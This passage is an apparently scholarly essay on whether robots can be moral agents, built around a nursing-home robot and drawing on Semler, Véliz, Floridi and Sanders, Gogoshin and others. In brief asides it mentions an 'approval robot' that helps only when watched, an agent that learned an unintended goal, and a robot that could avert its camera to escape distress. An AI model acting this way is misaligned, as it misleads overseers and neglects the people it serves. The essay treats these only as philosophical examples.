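Moral understanding is the most difficult of the four for Semler, because a robot could respond correctly to moral reasons by following a rulebook it didn't understand. She adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose a carer wrongly pulled a resident up by an injured shoulder. Someone who understands why this was wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude that pulling was wrong when told about the injury, and can identify the injury as the reason if told only that pulling was wrong. She can do the same in similar cases, such as when a carer takes a man by his burnt hand.

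None of these abilities obviously requires experience, and a language model might already show several of them in writing. But a critic could say that they amount only to an ability to talk about harm. According to Semler, Sliwa argued in 2017 that people can know an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and that emotional experience gives them a fuller grasp of what makes it wrong. Sliwa also allowed for other ways of gaining moral understanding, so her account doesn't rule out moral understanding in a robot that feels nothing.

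Semler also argues that people understand many harms they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. Ordinary sadness doesn't tell a person what severe depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

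These examples show that we don't need to have had the particular experience, but not that we could manage without any experience at all. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade, but this doesn't suggest that someone blind from birth could imagine blue. Similarly, people may understand that octopus suffering is bad because they have suffered in other ways, which is all that Véliz requires.

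Semler accepts that her examples involve conscious people and that nobody has yet encountered a being with moral understanding but no consciousness. She calls her claim partly speculative, but thinks her opponents must explain why knowing *that* pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt something bad should help anyone understand morality more widely.

We can at least partly meet the first demand by pointing out that the robot's knowledge would be second-hand. If asked why nobody should pull the resident by her shoulder, the robot could say that this would hurt her. If asked what is so bad about pain, it could say that people try hard to avoid it and report that it is awful. A nurse could say the same, but she also knows from her own experience that pain is awful. In this respect, the robot would be rather like Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend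 told her so.

If someone reads a resident's letters and she never finds out, she has been wronged even if it never causes her distress. Having felt pain is little help in understanding why this is wrong, or why it is wrong to draw up an unfair rota or break a promise to a man who has died. A robot without experiences might therefore understand some wrongs as well as anyone, but have to rely on what people tell it about others.

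It is unclear whether such a mixture is enough for moral agency. Semler thinks moral understanding doesn't have to be rich, and ordinary people's often isn't. But people's gaps differ from a robot's, and no known person lacks all first-hand knowledge of suffering. Neither side can point to a test case, because every universally accepted moral agent is conscious.

### Psychopaths and robots without emotions

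Psychopathy seems the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether morality requires feeling, because psychopaths can be intelligent and good at reading other people while feeling little for them. Véliz mentions them in reply to the suggestion that algorithms will become moral agents once they are intelligent enough. Since psychopaths have normal and sometimes above-normal general intelligence, she argues that intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to moral agency.

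As Semler explains, the philosopher Elisa Aaltola argues more specifically that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Affective empathy is feeling some of what someone else feels, while cognitive empathy is the ability to represent it. On the account Aaltola uses, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Jeanette Kennett had earlier used autism to argue that people can deliberate morally without empathy. Both arguments rely on sweeping generalisations about autistic people, who vary a great deal.

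Semler gives two other explanations of psychopaths' behaviour. They may be bad moral agents, who understand what is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they govern themselves poorly in general, rather than because they lack affective empathy.

Experiments haven't settled whether psychopaths understand right and wrong. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British secure hospitals distinguished less than other inmates between moral rules, such as not hitting people, and conventional ones, such as not talking in class. But inmates who want to make a good impression may call everything seriously wrong. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues therefore gave prisoners a list of acts, told them how many of these most people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick those acts out. The prisoners'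 overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, which fits the idea that many psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care enough.

Even if psychopaths lack moral agency because they lack affective empathy, a robot's situation is different. A psychopath still wants money, excitement and status, and has little concern for others to restrain him. The corridor robot has no such desires. With *w* = 1, it stops for residents even though it lacks affective empathy. The closest it comes to temptation is when a manager raises the value assigned to the laundry.

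Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think a robot's lack of emotion is an advantage. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they argue that people's feelings often lead them to act badly, so it is better to follow an ethical principle. They don't want ethical robots to have emotions, but insist that robots recognise ours and deal with them properly. In the same paper, Alejandro Rosas suggests that engineers could build a moral machine without the human temptation to favour oneself, one's family or one's group. He compares it to what Kant called a holy will, which naturally does what morality requires.

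A robot that recognises feelings but has none resembles the psychopath Aaltola describes, which is a reason to be uneasy about recommending one for a nursing home. The Andersons rely on the robot's ethical principle to keep it from acting like a psychopath. That is reasonable as long as the principle is sound and stays in place. But a robot like the aggressive one in the shell game could more easily frighten a resident further if it recognised that she was afraid.

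The Andersons also think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, object to treating all emotional robots as deceptive. They would ask whether a robot can coordinate emotionally with people, instead of whether it has inner emotions. If a resident trembles, for instance, the robot might slow down and lower its voice until she relaxes, and then adjust to her again. Experiments would have to show whether this works, and Damiano and Dumouchel would judge case by case whether such relationships are good for people. Their approach could make the robot easier to live with, but a robot that coordinates perfectly might still feel nothing, which is Véliz's complaint.

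### What feeling might contribute

Feeling could matter to morality as a source of knowledge about harm, as a motive, or as part of what morality is. The corridor robot could get much of this knowledge without feeling. A nurse who has slept badly on a hard bed may guess why a resident with dementia keeps shifting in her chair, even though the resident can't say. The robot could measure the pressure on the resident's skin and compare it with research on how long people can sit like that before it hurts. That research would depend on people who could describe their pain, and the robot would do worse than the nurse with discomforts nobody had studied.

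A motive seems even easier to supply. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally, and that something like a sentiment is also needed. Semler replies that a desire for others' good can motivate moral action without being felt. She adds that if people acted morally only for the sake of their own feelings, they would be egoists, which most philosophers deny they are. This second reply doesn't show that feeling is unnecessary, because a feeling can move someone without being her goal. Feeling alarmed may make a nurse run to a falling resident, but she runs to catch the resident, not to calm herself.

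Alarm also gets the nurse's attention and makes her stop what she is doing. Semler accepts that people without feelings might notice moral problems less readily and act too slowly. Engineers could give the robot a signal that interrupts its errand whenever its camera detects a possible fall. This signal would serve part of alarm's function even if the robot felt nothing.

If feeling is part of what morality is, nothing else can take its place. On this view, caring about the resident consists partly in feeling something for her, so a sensor and a weight could produce all the right behaviour without any caring. Of the three roles, only this one explains why a zombie wouldn't be a moral agent, because a zombie finds the right act and performs it as reliably as its human double.

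One can test this view by imagining a resident who learns that the nurse who looked after her for ten years never felt anything for her. She might be hurt and think she had been wrong about their relationship, but it is less clear that she should think the nurse hadn't acted morally. Kant gave most credit to a grieving man who helped others even when their troubles no longer moved him. But that man was conscious and had presumably cared about people before, so someone who admires him can still doubt whether a being that had never felt anything could deserve the same credit.

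### Giving a robot something to lose

Some researchers focus on how to build machines that feel, rather than on whether morality requires feeling. Asada's plan starts with artificial pain. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), start more broadly from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits they need to survive. They regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well this process is going. They therefore proposed robots that have to keep themselves intact, made of soft materials with sensors throughout, which would register a tear or too much pressure as a threat to their bodies. Such a machine might come to have something like feelings and to care about what it does.

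Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to morality in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotions, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. They want robots to be vulnerable and to have affective empathy, so that harm to others matters to them as harm to themselves does. This is nearly the opposite of what the Andersons recommend.

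Later work was mostly in software. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described a neural network that classified images, some of which helped or harmed its own ability to learn. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Man trained simulated agents to keep themselves in good condition. Some could observe a partner's condition, while others had their own condition tied to the partner's, so that the partner's distress made them worse off. Only the agents with tied conditions learned to help.

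This result doesn't show that affective empathy is necessary, because the agents that could only observe had no incentive to help. Their rewards depended only on their own condition, so their *w* was in effect 0. A robot that only observes a resident's condition will help her if its score includes her welfare.

The two designs can produce the same behavior. Suppose the corridor robot's own condition improves by 10 points if it continues and by 6 if it helps, and that a fraction *c* of the resident's 8-point loss passes into the robot's condition. Continuing is then worth 10 − 8*c*, so the robot helps once *c* is above 0.5, the same threshold as for *w*. But the tied robot helps in order to improve its own condition, and if its distress depends on seeing her, it could also relieve that distress by turning its camera to the wall. The students who watched Elaine receive shocks faced a similar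 temptation to leave. The weighted robot gains nothing by looking away, because its score includes her welfare and not its own distress.

None of these experiments shows that anything felt distress. The agents were trained to keep certain numbers within limits, and the soft-bodied machine with feelings was still a proposal. A robot that could suffer would be a moral patient, and the nursing home would have to justify sending it to catch a heavy resident who might break its arm.

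## Judging morality by behaviour, social role and accountability

People call a nurse kind because she comes when a resident falls and can explain why she did what she did, even though they can't check whether she feels anything for the residents. Some philosophers think such evidence should be enough for a robot too. Others consider the robot's social role, asking whether it keeps a community's rules and whether the community can hold it to account.

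### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of moral agency that doesn't depend on free will, mental states or responsibility. They call the result "mind-less morality". In their view, an agent is anything that meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
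- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A moral agent is an agent whose actions can do good or evil.

The corridor robot is interactive, because a stumble interrupts its errand. It is autonomous if its own clock starts the linen round at seven, but an alarm clock is autonomous in this sense too, and Gudmunsen had a much stronger kind of autonomy in mind. A robot with a fixed *w* never changes its rules, so it isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent. A robot that learned from experience to help residents might be adaptable.

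Whether it does depends on the set of observable features used to describe the system, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. The care staff and the engineers observe different features.

| Condition | Robot with a fixed *w* | Learning robot, as the staff see it | Learning robot, as its engineers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
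| Adaptability | No | Yes, because it used to drive past people and now stops | No, because its learning rule stays the same and only the stored numbers change |

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses a similar contrast to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It compares the user's view of an artificial agent with that of the designer, who can see the table that controls it. According to the paper, an agent that can't modify this table isn't a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

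The extra detail in the designer's view doesn't make it decisive. A neurologist might describe the nurse's brain as following the same laws of learning all her life, but nobody would conclude that she can't adapt. But if no level of description is the right one, whether the robot is a moral agent depends on who is asking. The staff want to know what it will do next, while the engineers want to know what to fix.

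Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil without mentioning motives. The assessor sets a threshold on something observable, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the nursing home measures the harm that the robot leaves a resident facing, and sets the limit at 5 points. With *w* = 1, the robot stops for her and stays within the limit. When the manager raises the value of the laundry to 15, the robot drives past and leaves her facing 8 points of harm, so it counts as evil. If the home had set the limit at 9, the same robot would count as good.

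An inspector would find this standard useful because she could check whether a robot meets it. However, most of the moral thinking falls to whoever sets the limit, and under it a robot that fails once in ten years is as evil as one that fails every day.

Floridi and Sanders accept that their approach makes many more things moral agents. Some thermostats learn when people are usually at home and adjust the heating schedule. Such a thermostat responds to the temperature, switches itself on by its own clock and revises its rules, and it can do harm by letting an old woman's bedroom get too cold, so it seems to be a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues would say it isn't an agent in any full sense, since they argue that even highly sophisticated AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Floridi and Sanders could answer that calling the thermostat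 a moral agent does no harm, because it doesn't imply that the thermostat has a mind or deserves blame, but the label then means little more than that somebody should monitor the thermostat.

### Judging robots as we judge each other

Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, also wants robots to explain themselves. She argues that we decide whether people are moral agents by looking at how they behave and listening to their reasons, to find out whether they understood the situation. She would apply the same criteria to robots and hold a robot morally responsible if it met them.

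She supports this by arguing that nobody can decide who really understands a moral situation and who only handles the words correctly. She also imagines a human mind transferred into a computer, and aliens who are actually robots. If a nurse's mind were transferred and the nurse still worried about the residents and explained her worries as before, it would seem arbitrary to stop treating her as responsible. It would seem just as arbitrary to stop treating alien neighbours as responsible after learning they were robots, if they had kept their promises for years.

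These cases are good arguments against the view that only flesh and blood can be moral. They give less support to the claim that the corridor robot can be moral, because the transferred nurse keeps the organisation of a human mind, which the robot never had. Even if nobody could tell who understands, there might still be a difference. The problem also looks less hopeless than it did in 2010, since researchers can now search for moral concepts inside a language model and change their strength, as Yu and colleagues did.

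Stated reasons are unreliable evidence about people too. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) points out that people tend to rationalise their actions afterwards. We also seldom ask for reasons unless something has gone wrong, so a nurse who helps to impress her supervisor may never have to explain why.

Johansson calls her test a moral Turing test, an idea the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine counts as intelligent if judges can't tell its performance from a person's. Ho explains in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that a driverless car passes the moral version in the domain of driving if nobody observing it from outside can tell it from a morally good human driver. By this standard, a robot that passed in every part of daily life would be a whole moral agent. To test the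 corridor robot, researchers could let a nurse steer it by remote control on some days and ask observers which stumbles she had dealt with.

A machine could fail the test by behaving too well, so Allen and his colleagues also described a comparative version. In it, judges assess how moral the machine and the person seem, and the machine passes if they don't judge it less moral.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried both versions in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, participants did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 passed the comparative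 version but failed the original, perhaps because its answers seemed too good. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A newer model might pass the original version by making a few human mistakes, but that wouldn't seem to be moral progress.

Even a clear pass would show only moral performance. The approval robot, which helps when bystanders are watching, would do very well if the judges were present.

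Ho has a different objection, which applies even to a robot that passes perfectly. Ho argues that moral reasons can depend on who is acting, and so rejects the "equivalence thesis", which holds that a person and a robot in the same situation have the same moral reasons. That thesis is natural if behaviour is all that matters. But if a girl is drowning and her father and a stranger are nearby, both good swimmers, both have reason to save her, and her father's reason is stronger. Ho thinks people also have a special reason to help each other just because they are people.

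The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who observed in *Freedom and Resentment* that people expect goodwill from each other, and react with gratitude when they get it and resentment when they don't. In Ho's example, Jane falls on the stairs, and Charlie, a stranger, walks away without a word. She can get up by herself but still resents him. In another version, Charlie comes over, and Jane waves and says she can manage, but he helps her anyway. Ho thinks people's reason to show each other goodwill could justify his help. A robot with no feelings or sense of self lacks that reason, so if a resident waved it away, it should perhaps back off sooner than a nurse would. Ho also thinks robots are less suited to blaming people.

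Many people in Jane's position would want Charlie to take no for an answer, so the example isn't entirely convincing. But if Ho is right about even a few cases, a robot that copied the best nurse exactly would sometimes do the wrong thing and still get full marks on a moral Turing test. Ho grants for the sake of argument that such a robot is a moral agent, so the objection is only to judging robots by human conduct.

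### Morality as what keeps a group together

Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, defines morality by its purpose, which he takes to be the well-being of a group and its members. People who agree not to rob or hurt each other, and who help each other in hard times, do better than people who fend for themselves. In his view, an agent must consider others' interests before it acts in order to behave morally. He also accepts computationalism, roughly the view that thinking is a form of computation. If that is true, a machine made of different materials from us could think as we do, and Davenport finds nothing in the purpose of morality that restricts it to living things. He concludes that artificial moral agents are possible.

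Kokkonen's argument didn't show that the corridor robot was already moral to a small degree. Davenport's account comes closer, since a positive *w* is one way of considering the resident's interests. But he also assumes that moral agents have needs and benefit from cooperating. The robot gets nothing from the residents in return for its help and would be no worse off if they all refused to deal with it.

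Davenport suggests we judge acts instead of agents, by asking whether an act fits the group's norms. This makes it hard to criticise a group whose norms are bad. He acknowledges this problem, and says societies need some misfits, such as the suffragettes, to push them to include more people. A robot built to fit in is unlikely to be such a misfit.

He would also give up the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. Every agent would deserve the group's benefits as long as it followed the group's morals. A resident with dementia who hits the staff can't meet that condition. The usual view protects her better because it counts her as a moral patient however she behaves.

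Davenport answers the objection that a robot's programmer is responsible for whatever it does by distinguishing the robot's hardware, its learning mechanism and the rules it learns through experience. He holds the manufacturer responsible for the hardware and the learning mechanism, and a programmer responsible for any rules she enters herself. But if the robot picks up a rule "in its travels", Davenport thinks only the robot is to blame for it. In a nursing home, though, a manager controls those travels by deciding which corridors the robot works in and which nurses it learns from.

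In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Bryson (2016) also traces ethics to the needs of societies, but thinks we shouldn't build machines that we would have to treat as moral agents. She proposes that an action is moral if the agent has more than one option, a society considers one of them more beneficial than the others, and the agent can recognise which one the society approves of and act on this. She has no doubt that some machines could act morally in this sense. A trained dog can meet these conditions, and a robot with a written constitution might. The corridor robot probably can't if it has only *w*, because it estimates harm without representing anyone's approval.

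Bryson thinks the important question is what status we should give machines and design them to deserve. She argues that people control when and how a robot comes into existence, so they would be disowning their responsibility if they blamed it for what they designed it to do. If a man's dog or car kills a child, he isn't guilty of murder, but he can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. She sees no reason to treat robots differently, and fears that citizens might blame a robot instead of a politician for needless deaths in a war. She would also rule out building robots that could suffer or long for higher status, and concludes that we are obliged not to build AI that we would have obligations to.

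Bryson says people have "perfect control" over how a robot is created, which is too strong for robots that learn. She thinks the principles of machine learning are well enough understood for moral clarity, and that designers have to watch for surprises. But the researchers who trained the coin-seeking agent understood those principles, and the agent still learned an aim they hadn't given it. They can have a duty to watch for such results even if they didn't choose them.

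According to Gogoshin, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe (2020) think the debate is full of conceptual confusion. They see no hope of reconciling those who look for the traditional features of a moral agent with those who look for its functions. They would instead ask which machines should become part of society, and to what extent. The nursing home could ask whether to let the robot work alone at night, or whether the robot should ever hold on to a resident who tells it to let go. Véliz and Floridi could agree on both questions even if they disagreed about what a moral agent is.

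Some practical questions still depend on whether machines have mental states. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems, even if their decisions are reliable and accurate. She thinks these systems have no mental states and so can't act, so delegating to them replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. Whether a nursing home should worry about this depends on whether she is right about the systems.

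### Can anyone punish a robot?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it isn't fair to blame the programmers or the officer who sent the aircraft if it made a choice that they could neither predict nor control. He thought the machine can't be held responsible either, since that requires being able to punish it, and nobody can punish a machine because it can't suffer. Since he believed that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

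If the corridor robot broke a resident's hip, the nursing home could lock it in a cupboard for a month, but that would be no hardship for the robot. The home could also change the robot's program to make another accident less likely. Preventing further harm is one purpose of punishment, but most people would call this change a repair.

Gogoshin thinks responsibility requires less than Sparrow thinks it does. Like Ho, she starts from Strawson, but her conclusion favours robots. On this approach, being responsible means being a fitting target of practices such as praise and blame. She argues that these practices mostly respond to behaviour, because we can't observe people's motives, and mostly train behaviour too.

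Gogoshin gives the example of a man who promises to help a friend move but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. When the friend finds out, he resents it. The man already knew that he should keep his promise, so the resentment doesn't teach him that. But it is unpleasant, and he may keep future promises to avoid it. If this is how we make each other responsible, she argues, then we require each other to have the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot that had this capacity would be morally responsible and could belong to the moral community. She doesn't claim that it would be morally autonomous, which would involve acting for moral reasons, and she doesn't think engineers should aim for that.

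Strawson himself thought that motives matter a great deal to praise and blame. He pointed out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. People often misjudge motives, but they still take them into account. A resident who learned that a nurse had bruised her arm on purpose would react very differently from one who learned that the nurse had slipped.

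Under Gogoshin's standard, adults who consistently break moral norms also aren't responsible, because they lack the capacity to behave reliably, even though other people treat them as responsible. She accepts this strange consequence. A nurse who stole from residents every week would be less responsible than one who stole once. Similarly, the corridor robot would be responsible while it worked well and would stop being responsible if it kept knocking people over, which is when the residents' families would most want somebody to answer for it.

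She agrees that robots can't feel guilty or suffer from blame, and that blaming them could turn them into scapegoats. But she appeals to the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being an appropriate person to blame. We can think that a dead man was to blame for something without seeing any point in reproaching him. If the distinction holds, the fact that we can't punish a robot doesn't prove that it isn't responsible. But the distinction doesn't address Sparrow's practical worry, because a family that wants an apology gets no more from a blameworthy robot than from any other robot.

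Responsibility may also have parts that a robot could acquire separately. As Gogoshin explains, the philosopher Daniel Tigard distinguishes attributability, which concerns an agent's character, from accountability, which concerns its regard for others, and answerability, which concerns its judgements. If the corridor robot's language model could accurately report why the robot had driven past someone, the robot might be answerable for driving past but not accountable, because it had no regard for her.

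*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) discusses the view that we should call certain AI systems moral agents because doing so benefits the people they affect, but should direct blame and praise to humans. On this view, the humans who are causally accountable for what the systems do may face sanctions or rewards, whether or not they intended the outcome. The paper concludes from a meta-analysis of psychological experiments that this is close to how ordinary people think. Sparrow would call it unfair to punish an engineer for something she couldn't have foreseen. But the manufacturer of a nursing-home robot could pay compensation for a resident's broken hip without anyone having to claim that the engineer was guilty.

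### Doing wrong without having to answer for it

Semler distinguishes acting wrongly from being responsible for it. If someone forces Kanav to steal his coworker's dog, Kanav still does something wrong, but he isn't responsible for it. She calls an agent that can act wrongly a deontic moral agent, and one that can also deserve blame a responsible moral agent.

Semler thinks some people are deontic agents without being responsible ones. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment. He kills animals, and eventually a woman, without intending to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. It would be harsh to hold him fully responsible, but strange to say that he did nothing wrong. Semler thinks the same of children old enough to have some idea of morality.

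Semler thinks a robot could have the capacities needed for both deontic and responsible agency without being conscious. A deontic agent needs intentional action and moral concepts, while a responsible agent also needs moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. A lion acts intentionally when it kills a gazelle, but it does nothing wrong because it has no moral concepts. Semler also excludes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him.

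Like Semler's deontic agents, Rowlands's moral subjects aren't responsible for what they do, but they don't need moral concepts, so the rat that frees its companion could be a moral subject without being a deontic agent. Semler requires moral concepts because it would be unfair to hold agents to standards they can't make sense of. But that unfairness seems a better reason not to blame them than to deny that they can act wrongly, and Semler herself distinguishes blame from wrongdoing.

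Her distinction supports Floridi and Sanders's claim that something can be a source of moral action without being responsible. Their example is Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother. But Semler thinks a moral agent must have mental states, and she denies that existing AI systems have any. On her view, then, none of them is even a deontic moral agent, however well it behaves.

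This affects how we should judge the broken hip. If the corridor robot can't act wrongly, the injury was bad, but there was no wrongdoing by the robot for anyone to answer for. Semler compares such cases to a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If money disappears, the manager has done something wrong, but the giraffe hasn't.

In a responsibility gap, someone acts wrongly but nobody is responsible for that act. This requires a deontic agent, meaning one that can act rightly or wrongly, that isn't a responsible agent. For example, if somebody put a child in charge of welfare benefits and the child distributed them unfairly, the child would do wrong without being responsible. Whoever appointed the child would be responsible for the appointment, but not for the unfair distribution.

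If Semler is right, making the corridor robot more like a moral agent could at first make accidents harder to deal with. Once it had intentions and a few moral concepts, it could wrong a resident without being responsible for it. This gap in responsibility would close only if engineers also gave it moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. A nursing home that wants to know whom to hold responsible might prefer a robot without the intentions and moral concepts needed to act wrongly.

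### What makes people see a robot as moral

People praise and blame robots without first deciding what a moral agent is. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies to find out what leads people to see machines as moral agents. Humanlike behaviour and appearance can make a difference, as can the age of the person judging and the setting, such as a military one. People seem to credit machines with "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. Researchers developed a direct measure of this only recently, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame, which are harder to interpret because someone may blame a machine without thinking it has done a moral wrong.

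Some of these influences have nothing to do with how the machine makes decisions. Suppose the nursing home gave the corridor robot a face and a gentle voice but didn't change its program. Residents might see it as kinder, yet it would still stop for the same people at the same moments. Kant and Arpaly would have no reason to give it more credit. Neither would Johansson, unless its conduct or explanations had improved. People might also give too little credit to a robot with excellent moral judgement if it looked like a plain metal box.

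A robot's reputation can depend on what other machines do. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that immoral actions by one AI made people more likely to see other AIs as acting immorally and less likely to see them as acting morally. Residents who heard that a robot in another town had dropped someone might think worse of the corridor robot, although its own behaviour had not changed.

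So far, people seem to rate machines' agency low. The Sentience Institute (2025) reports a study in which 975 participants rated 26 entities, including various AI systems. On capacities such as planning and acting, the AI systems generally came between inanimate objects and ants. But opinions may change as machines do, and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the paper about this study, warns that if people credited a chatbot or a driverless car with as much moral agency as a corporation, they might stop holding its developers responsible for the harm it does. In the nursing home, the family might be so angry with the robot for driving past their mother that they wouldn't ask who had raised the value of the laundry.
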